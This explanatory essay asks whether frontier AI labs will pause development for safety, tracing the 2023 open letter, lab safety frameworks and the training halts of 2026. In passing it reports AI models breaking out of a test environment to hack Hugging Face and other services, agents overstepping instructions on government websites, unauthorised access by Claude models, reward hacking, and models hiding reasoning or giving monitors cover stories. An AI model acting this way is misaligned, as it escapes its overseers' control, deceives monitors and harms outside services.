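# Would Any Frontier AI Lab Pause Development for Safety? The Evidence

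## What counts as a pause, and what labs were first asked to do

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the current limit of capability. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 such companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the protections a model needs based on its dangerous abilities. Some versions include a promise to stop work if those protections are missing. Critics doubted from the start that a company would keep such a promise if doing so meant losing revenue or a lead over rivals, and for three years neither side had much evidence from what companies actually did. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic announced that they had halted parts of their training on safety grounds. The halts were short or partial, and people now disagree about what they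 imply for a longer halt with greater losses.

The word "pause" now covers very different acts. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off a training run by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) called this a delay in the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, while StanislavKrym (2026) used the stronger word "paused" in the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. "Delay" fits better because the run had not begun. Strictly, a pause is a temporary stop, for safety reasons, to the training, testing or internal use of frontier models.

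### How a frontier model comes into being

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns from a large amount of data, mostly by predicting what comes next in a text, and gains broad knowledge but little skill at completing tasks. It learns much of that skill through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks by trial and error inside "environments", software with a goal, some tools and a grader. The model earns a reward when the grader scores an attempt well. It can also learn to cheat the grader, which researchers call reward hacking.

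Labs test the model during and after training. Staff and outside evaluators check it for dangerous abilities, sometimes with its safeguards reduced, because safeguards would hide some of what it can do. Employees also use the model inside the company, for example as a coding agent, before it is released to customers.

A model can do harm well before release. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Delaying only the release does not reduce that kind of risk.

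Labs can hold back at any stage of development, and in 2026 they did so at every stage. Anthropic postponed a pretraining run. OpenAI stopped some RL training for two weeks. It also suspended some use of frontier models on its research computers where the models could execute code or reach the internet, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and withheld a finished model from release.

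### From a withheld release to an open-ended stop

The last of these, withholding a release, is the weakest kind of restraint, because development and internal use may continue. The newsletter article *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* recalls that OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and later delayed GPT-4 for seven months of testing. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal system called "Model 2" that was apparently more powerful than the best model it then offered. The company had no plan to release it but was not slowing development broadly, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model gives up revenue but need not slow research, and it may even help the lab's researchers, who have a tool their rivals lack.

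A delayed start does more, since it pushes back the next generation of models, but the engineers and computers can do other work in the meantime. Interrupting a run already under way is more disruptive. OpenAI did this in the summer of 2026, when it stopped RL training for two weeks. It announced at the same time that its "largest planned frontier RL run" would stay on hold. News reports called both measures a pause, but the second was a delayed start, since that run was only planned.

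A lab that pauses all its frontier training has no stronger model on the way until the pause ends. OpenAI came nearest to this in September 2026. It halted training of its latest models after its agents went beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

An open-ended stop, the strongest kind of pause, lasts until some condition is met, which may never happen. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, takes a related view in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He would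 pause AI research and development as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown. No lab has done anything like this. Amodei rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible. The stop he promises would be open-ended, and he gives no threshold for triggering it.

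Labs now prefer the word "pacing", which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei wrote in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A lab can pause as a way of pacing, and Anthropic presented its own pauses that way.

### Five questions to ask of any pause

The scale sorts restraint by kind and is a poor measure of its amount. Delaying one important run by six weeks may well be a bigger sacrifice for a company than halting everything for two days. Five questions help cover what the scale leaves out.

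1. What stopped? During OpenAI's August measures smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products all continued, as Fortune reported. The narrower the halt, the less it says about willingness to stop the whole enterprise.

2. For how long? The useful yardstick is the distance between competitors. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same yardstick a year's pause could put the leading company behind.

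3. What triggered it? It may have been an accident, a worrying test result, or neither. A company that stops after a public accident is under pressure to be seen doing something, so the stop is weaker evidence of self-restraint than one with no scandal behind it. An AI commentator known as Roon, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the summer's pauses but hoped that next time labs would act "before there's any absurd loss of control events", as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported.

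4. What did it cost? OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but put no sum on them. The one cost for which it gave a figure was its new monitoring, at roughly 20% of the computing under watch, and that expense goes on after training resumes. Cost matters because a cheap pause is easy to imitate: a company with no intention of ever making a real sacrifice could afford one too.

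5. Who decided on the restart? In September OpenAI undertook to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. By 23 October it had resumed, after tightening security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had set the condition and, on its own wording, it was the company's confidence that counted. Amodei has committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. They could check a judgement of this sort, but access is not a veto.

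### The open letter of March 2023

The first prominent request for a pause came in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared, externally audited safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

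The institute clarified its request in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). The pause was meant only for the very few companies able to train models more powerful than GPT-4, and it would not halt all AI research or take existing products off the market. Because "more powerful than GPT-4" is hard to define, the institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for power and pausing runs above some threshold. In response to fears that other countries would catch up, it said six months was too short for that. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for continuing.

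More than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed by the end of March, by the institute's count, and the total later reached 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in the field, signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* from Mila, the Quebec institute he founded. He and the computer scientist Stuart Russell had also advised on the text. The letter leaked before its planned publication and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed, so the early lists are not fully reliable. The signatures that mattered, however, were official ones from a handful of companies.

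No lab complied. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI unilaterally paused training over safety for the first time in its ten-year history, according to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*.

Judged by the five questions, the letter was clear about what should stop and the minimum length of the pause, but a lab that agreed to it could not have known when it could resume training. The letter did not specify who would decide whether the new protocols were good enough, and the institute conceded within days that the governance work it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

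### The conditional promise

The labs promised to stop if a model could do X and protection Y was missing, but they set no date for stopping. X is a capability threshold, such as a certain level of skill at attacking computer systems. Y might be security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model, or monitoring that catches misbehaviour in time. The developer tests the model during development and continues work while the model is below the threshold. If the model reaches the threshold and Y is not in place, the developer holds back until it is. Holding back can range from keeping the model off the market to ending its training.

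Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes Anthropic's original version as a "binary trigger", under which the company would stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI then committed to slowing work on Astra until the right safeguards existed, as its framework required.

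A lab would prefer this to a moratorium because the promise requires almost nothing when the company makes it and restricts the company only if the danger appears. It also answers Amodei, who still objects to the 2023 letter by asking, "what would you do with the extra time?" He argues that the models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Under a conditional promise, the lab would use the time to build Y. His objection is strong against a pause for technical research but weaker against the rest of the letter, since auditors and regulators could have used six months whatever the models were like. He also heads a company that would have had to stop.

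Another hope was that legislators would find it easier to require a protection of all developers once several had adopted it voluntarily.

The arrangement also leaves the lab in charge, since it chooses X, runs the tests, judges whether Y is adequate and can rewrite the whole policy. A lab can make such a promise without consulting its rivals, but keeping it is harder. Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, and one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The Future of Life Institute had already written in 2023 that the labs would probably like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to carry on.

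### Chronology and the three positions

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter.
- September to December 2023: Anthropic and then OpenAI publish their first safety frameworks.
- February 2026: Anthropic drops its pledge to stop training at a set threshold.
- June 2026: Anthropic calls for a global pause, provided that labs in several countries stop together and others can verify it, as analysts at Fudan University recount.
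- July 2026: OpenAI models hack Hugging Face, and Anthropic reports three cases of unauthorised access by Claude models.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some RL training and keeps its largest planned run on hold.
- 31 August 2026: Anthropic discloses that it paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.
- 25–26 September 2026: OpenAI halts training of its latest models.
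- 23 October 2026: OpenAI announces that training has resumed.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces that it has put off its next pretraining run from November to January, so that in December the run has yet to begin.

Readers of this record fall into three groups. Sceptics think no lab will stop when it has a lot to lose by stopping, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the head of the leading company set the pace of AI. Others expect labs to hold back on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, implied this when he wrote that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). A middle group thinks a lab will stop for long only if its rivals stop too.

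## The case that no lab will stop when stopping is costly

A sceptic can accept that AI executives are sincere. Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, grants that Amodei believes his own warnings but finds that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". On this view, the problem is the company's situation, and having a sincere chief executive does not change it.

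The full sceptical case has four premises. First, a lab that stops loses its lead, its staff and its investors' money. Second, the lab itself judges whether its model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Third, it can rewrite its promises when they start to harm its interests. Fourth, its warnings of danger also advertise its product, so they are poor evidence that it will act on them. Few critics argue all four, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true.

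### What a lab would lose

Many lab employees accept the point about competition. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development deliberately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signatories acknowledged no lab could realistically ease off alone under "intense competitive pressure". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both cooperated than if neither did. Experts told Fortune (2026) that week that a company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. According to Lawfare, no lab heeded the 2023 open letter because none could be confident that the others would follow.

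Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, agreed, writing in a personal capacity, that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

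This is good evidence about motive, since Marks still worked for one of the companies he described, but weaker evidence about conduct. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what would come later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought his colleagues' fear of OpenAI and China was sometimes excessive and helped them justify pressing ahead.

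Anthropic has a reason to stay in front that an ordinary company lacks. Its "race to the top" strategy is to adopt responsible practices and use market pressure to make others copy them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, and that this draws its rivals into both races. Amodei denies that the strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But Mowshowitz points out that a lab could set an example from second place, and Amodei's own account of how the influence works supports this. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies then take an interest in the practice. This requires Anthropic to be an attractive employer, which is easier than having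 the strongest model.

Labs also face financial pressure not to stop. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, and by September its expected valuation was approaching $2 trillion, Nolan reported, while OpenAI was preparing its own offering. Karpf said of Amodei, "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Early in 2026, Amodei himself had said that proposing even slight restraint left him with "many trillions of dollars of capital lined up against me".

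Some critics think the labs exaggerate this cost. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, says the current danger comes from one kind of system, agents built on language models that work for long periods without supervision and with dangerous tools. He argues that labs could stop racing to extend these agents without much financial sacrifice. Amodei made a similar argument at a conference in September, saying that even if AI froze where it was, companies were using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

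A lab that stopped training could keep selling its existing models, perhaps for years. That would help if every lab stopped, but if only one did, its customers could leave for a rival's newer model, and the old model's untapped uses would not keep them.

### Who judges the danger, and who can change the promise

In August 2026 the two leading labs reached opposite conclusions about whether to pause. On 14 August Anthropic published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards described there. Four days later OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, Axios reported. Their situations differed somewhat, since OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, while Anthropic's had reached the internet through access staff accidentally gave them. OpenAI also had to deal with Astra's possibly critical cyber capabilities. Both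 decisions may have been reasonable, but no outsider had the power to overrule either company. By the end of the month Anthropic had disclosed a partial training pause of its own.

Amodei proposes embedding evaluators in AI companies and cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf replies that governments require those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. He then asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf argues that evaluators with the same skills and much smaller salaries will eventually apply for jobs there. If their pay matches Anthropic's, he argues, the money will come from funders invested in the company's success. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Amodei names the evaluation group METR as an example, but Karpf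 quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

Conflicts of interest like this are common in auditing and do not make every audit worthless. Even without a veto, an evaluator who can publish findings may embarrass a company into stopping.

The labs' promises are no firmer. Karpf describes Amodei's proposals as "all subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way", and the company had dropped its pledge to stop training seven months before he wrote. On the day OpenAI announced its August pause, it also said it was rewriting its own framework. It had a fair reason, since most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers in it were theoretical. But it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is revising a promise for a good reason or just a convenient one, especially when it does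 so just as the promise begins to apply.

Some critics conclude that only an outside power can stop a lab. Karpf wants the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, goes much further. At a conference in New York in November 2026, he called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as those that predict protein structures. Under his proposal, labs could still sell access to existing models. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but the companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Coxon also thinks a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities may prove necessary, according to Calcalist's *Gambling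 with our lives*.

Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered Hendrycks that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". His objection is to the ban, so even if he is right, the sceptics could also be right that no lab will stop when stopping would hurt it. The companies' public position has also changed since the period Hendrycks described. In September OpenAI said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements, and its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote of "determining when and how development should slow or stop", according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Sceptics will want to see whether that support lasts once there is a bill that would hurt the company's interests.

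### Danger as advertising

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic argued that, because AI might soon design its own successors, the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University who writes about algorithms and society, told Scientific American for its article *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He had read the essays of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train".

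Critics suspect that when a company calls its model too dangerous to release, it is also telling investors that the model is very powerful. The company may also attract regulation that suits it. Karpf says Amodei has consistently wanted only rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as a legal duty on every lab to carry out tests that Anthropic already runs. Critics also point out that Anthropic's June call came days after it filed for its listing. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes this timing. Quartz wrote that Amodei had delivered an earlier warning "from a podium built out of venture capital".

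The timing is weak evidence, because a company that publishes warnings all year will publish some of them near any financial event. Fear of AI among researchers also predates these share offerings. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on human extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

The best evidence that the fear is real comes from people who gained nothing by voicing it. "This is not a marketing stunt," Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic after four months. He left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, although he kept a stake in OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed, publicly agreed with him and put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*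 also quotes Hubinger as saying that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", an admission unlikely to have been made for publicity.

The warnings may still help the company commercially. The premise is sound if limited to the claim that a lab can profit from talking about danger, so that talk alone is weak evidence of a willingness to stop. Giansiracusa goes further and claims that the June call was not genuine, but this is a guess about what Amodei thinks. Karpf, who is no friendlier to the company, guesses that the call was genuine.

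### What executives have said about stopping

In March 2023 Anthropic said that if safety proved extremely hard, its role might include helping to direct collective effort towards research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". But in a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". According to Quartz's summary, he argued that the prize was so great that nobody in the race could be trusted to slow down.

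At about the same time, he said that he was "not at all an advocate" of stopping or pausing the technology, and that stopping was "just not possible". He cited the capital working against any restraint and foreign competition: "We have geopolitical adversaries; they're not going to not make the technology".

By September Amodei was asking the industry to slow down but still ruled out a halt, and he has held that position since. His view of China did change. Mowshowitz notes that in the November essay Amodei thought America had other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Some Chinese AI experts rejected the American calls to slow down and argued that innovation should continue alongside safety measures, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

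OpenAI's leaders made a similar argument that month. Altman wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress would remain rapid, but that it "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He added that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", which is nearly the reverse of the argument from China. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Pachocki wants labs to slow down voluntarily and would accept binding rules. He also believes that stronger AI will help make later AI safe, which gives anyone who shares that belief a lasting reason not to stop for long.

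Mark Zuckerberg of Meta used the language of national competition most plainly. "Our goal should be for American open source models to be the best globally," he wrote in August, in an essay quoted by Fortune (2026). He objects to labs stopping together, but does not say that a lab cannot stop. "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination," he said in an interview that September, adding that a lab which finds a problem should take the time it needs, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). His proof was only a delayed release, in which Meta held back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs their chips, agreed that a company with an unsafe product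 should pause, but said that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can".

The sceptics have less to quote from the other two large labs. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI both supported Amodei's call for pacing in September, The Express Tribune reported. Giansiracusa had said in June that "Elon Musk would never slow down". Musk's public support for pacing does not settle whether that judgement of him was right, because supporting a proposal requires nothing of him until somebody asks xAI to carry it out.

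The statements support much of the sceptics' case. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both rule out a general stop, and Zuckerberg sees no need for a joint one. Yet nearly all of these executives accept that a lab should hold back when it finds a serious problem, which leaves room for the short, partial pauses that followed. The White House's science adviser retorted that labs are free to stop if they believe their products are dangerous, according to *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026).

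### The forecast and the summer pauses

"Zero chance there will be a slowdown," Giansiracusa said in June 2026 about a proposal for a worldwide, coordinated brake. Nothing of that kind has happened. But before the end of August, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that they had halted some of their training, which would contradict a broader claim that no lab would slow any of its work.

Sceptics can also point to what happened during the pauses. OpenAI told reporters in September that on 28 August, ten days after announcing its pause, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* objected on 22 September that "every one of them is still building what it says it fears." Within four days OpenAI had halted training of its latest models, but it resumed the following month.

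The premise that labs judge their own thresholds still holds, since OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to stop and for how long. They can also still rewrite their promises, but a promise that a company can rewrite can sometimes restrain it. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because of a threshold in its own framework, while it was already planning to replace that framework.

The claim about publicity is in tension with the claim about cost. If pausing makes a lab look responsible to regulators and future shareholders, a pause is partly an investment, and we should expect more of them. But if investors punish any loss of pace, a pause is poor publicity. A sceptic can hold both claims only by arguing that labs will pause when they gain more in reputation than they lose by pausing, which would mostly mean short pauses after a public accident. OpenAI's halts fit that description well. Anthropic's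 six-week postponement in November fits less easily, because six weeks is a large part of a typical lead over competitors.

The claim about cost needs the most qualification. Two companies announced training pauses while preparing to sell shares to the public, so fear of investors does not prevent every pause. Pausing may also help a company keep staff, rather than drive them away as the sceptics argue. Coxon left because his employer was racing. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). After several more departures from OpenAI in 2026, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety non-profit Fathom told Axios that even more of its researchers would have left without the August pause. Refusing to pause can therefore also hurt a company that depends on a small number of researchers,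 many of whom are frightened of what they are building.

Sceptics can still claim that no lab will choose to stop for long enough for its rivals to overtake it. The events of 2026 do not contradict this, since no lab has yet stopped for that long. But sceptics should say in advance how long that is. Otherwise they can dismiss any pause a lab survives as too short to test the claim.

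## The case that labs will hold back on their own

People who expect labs to restrain themselves argue from the labs' self-interest, since careful conduct may win a lab staff and customers, and a model that escapes control may damage its maker first. They can also point to four models that OpenAI and Anthropic kept from the public for months between 2019 and the spring of 2026, without waiting for any rival to agree to do the same.

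### The race to the top

Amodei presents Anthropic's strategy as a middle way between staying out of AI, which would forgo its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, and building it recklessly fast. By building carefully and still making money, Anthropic would lead AI companies to compete on safety.

When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies consider adopting it to avoid losing more people. Anthropic co-founder Dario Amodei reports that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Once every lab has the practice, it no longer puts any of them at a disadvantage. In a 2024 Time interview published in Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei said he wanted to "change the ecosystem so there is no prisoner's dilemma". Jack Clark, another co-founder, made a commercial argument: "we will show in business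 that a safer technology makes more money".

The best-known example is the safety framework. Anthropic's came first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with similar policies. The theory predicts this order, but Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that regulatory pressure on all the labs could also explain the similarity. Mowshowitz raises a separate worry, that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whichever practice it admires, which would give the other companies a false idea of what matters to the people they are trying to hire.

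The theory is harder to apply to a pause. A lab can easily copy a published policy, and it can admit an outside evaluator without slowing its research much. A pause, however, shrinks the lab's lead, and Amodei says the race to the top works better for the company in front, though it still works somewhat for the others. A lab that pauses therefore loses some of the influence that was supposed to make its rivals follow. Someone at Anthropic concluded in a public comment this autumn that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate who follows the company closely, included the remark in a list of complaints, and Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled it better, as Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

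A defender of Amodei's argument can reply that a pause may help a lab recruit, since some staff have already left because their lab refused to pause. This is a plausible extension of the argument, but Amodei has given no example of one lab's pause leading another to pause. The first lab to announce a training pause was OpenAI, not Amodei's company, Anthropic.

### Amodei's promise to stop

Amodei promised, in a single parenthesis in his November essay, that Anthropic would stop if it lost faith in safe AI. This goes further than the plan he described to Time in 2024, which covered three situations. If making AI safe turned out to be easy, Anthropic would forge ahead and concentrate on preventing misuse. If it was hard, the company would work on the technical breakthroughs needed. If it was close to impossible, Anthropic would gather "very strong evidence" and warn government officials of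 a clear and present danger. In Perrigo's account in Time, he did not say that the company would stop its own work in that last situation.

However, the condition for stopping is very demanding. It depends on whether anyone can build AI safely at all, and an accident or a bad test result rarely shows that no one can. After each one, a lab can reasonably conclude that it made a mistake it now knows how to fix. Anthropic could therefore have a long series of incidents and never stop, without breaking its promise.

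Anthropic has some legal room to keep the promise. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance stockholders' financial interests with the interests of other people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. New shareholders who disliked a pause could hurt the company by selling their shares, but they could not outvote the founders. This weakens the sceptics' claim that investors would make a pause impossible.

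Still, the structure permits a sacrifice but does not require one, and the people who could make it have described a different plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as meaning that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will limit the pace of frontier development only if the whole industry does. In his reading, Anthropic also treats AI that improves AI as the core of its business and expects to lose to its rivals without it. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic announced that it had put off a training run without waiting for anyone else, so it has already gone a little further than he expected.

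### Why an uncontrolled model threatens its maker

A lab also has a self-interested reason to hold back that doesn't depend on recruits or rivals, because it is the first and heaviest user of its own models. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. If the model misbehaved while doing that work, it could spoil the research, leave security holes in the company's systems or corrupt the training of later models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave investors this warning in its filing. A lab that kept building on such a model would damage its own product.

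The lab could also face ruinous legal claims. Amodei thinks AI companies should be liable for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care. Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident, which would leave the company to bear the loss. If the worst happened, the staff and their families would be among the victims. Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, which gives him a personal reason to want a dangerous project stopped.

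Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect. The reasoning is still sound, because self-interest is enough to make a chemical company shut down a reactor that is about to explode inside its own plant.

Self-interest will stop a lab only if the lab can see the danger, and that may get harder as models improve. Anthropic told investors that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that researchers at the leading labs have seen internal models hide their reasoning or offer a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors.

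The lab's interests also differ from everybody else's. It keeps most of the profit from a successful model, but it can't lose more than it owns. If an accident did damage worth ten times the company's value, the courts could take the whole company and nine-tenths of the damage would still be uncompensated. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore still leave the company far less careful than the public would want. Mowshowitz regards liability as a vital tool but agrees with Amodei that it cannot ensure safety alone. Self-interest gives a lab good reason to fix a model that is damaging its own work, but a weaker reason to accept a long delay to avoid a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

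### Four models held back

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, in February 2019, but at first published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI worried about what people would do with a machine that wrote convincing text on demand. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls the worry highly reasonable at the time, although GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. OpenAI therefore held back without proof of danger, but it gave up little revenue by waiting, because it did not yet sell access to its models.

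Anthropic's first decision to hold back a model cost more. In the summer of 2022, the company had about 50 employees and had just finished training the first Claude. Amodei knew that releasing it could make Anthropic rich and famous, but he held it back for more safety testing, mainly because he feared starting a race to build bigger and more dangerous systems. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Claude reached the public in March 2023, according to NDTV. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and Amodei has called it "very commercially expensive", as Tech Newsday reported in *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). But nobody could have known how much a chatbot was worth until ChatGPT succeeded, so Amodei accepted only the risk of a large loss, which is less than knowingly giving up billions.

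The episode also fits badly with the idea of a race to the top, because Anthropic set an example of restraint and its main rival still launched a similar product within months. Amodei told Time that he suspected he had done the right thing but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

OpenAI was holding back a stronger model of its own during those months. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after seven months of testing and adjustment. Some of that time was ordinary product development, so not all seven months count as restraint. During the same period, OpenAI also launched ChatGPT, which ran on an older model and set off the competition that Amodei had hoped to avoid.

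The fourth case had the clearest reason. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) tied wider release of such models to safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs. By October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos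 5.1, to security professionals who qualified.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the restriction was necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, 2026). Mythos is better evidence of self-restraint than the other three cases because the danger was concrete and Anthropic acted before any public accident forced it to.

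### Harm from models nobody has released

In all four cases the lab withheld a product but kept developing AI. How much that matters depends on the harm. If the fear is that criminals will use a model to break into banks, keeping it from the public directly addresses the threat because criminals can't get access to it. Anthropic withheld Mythos for that reason.

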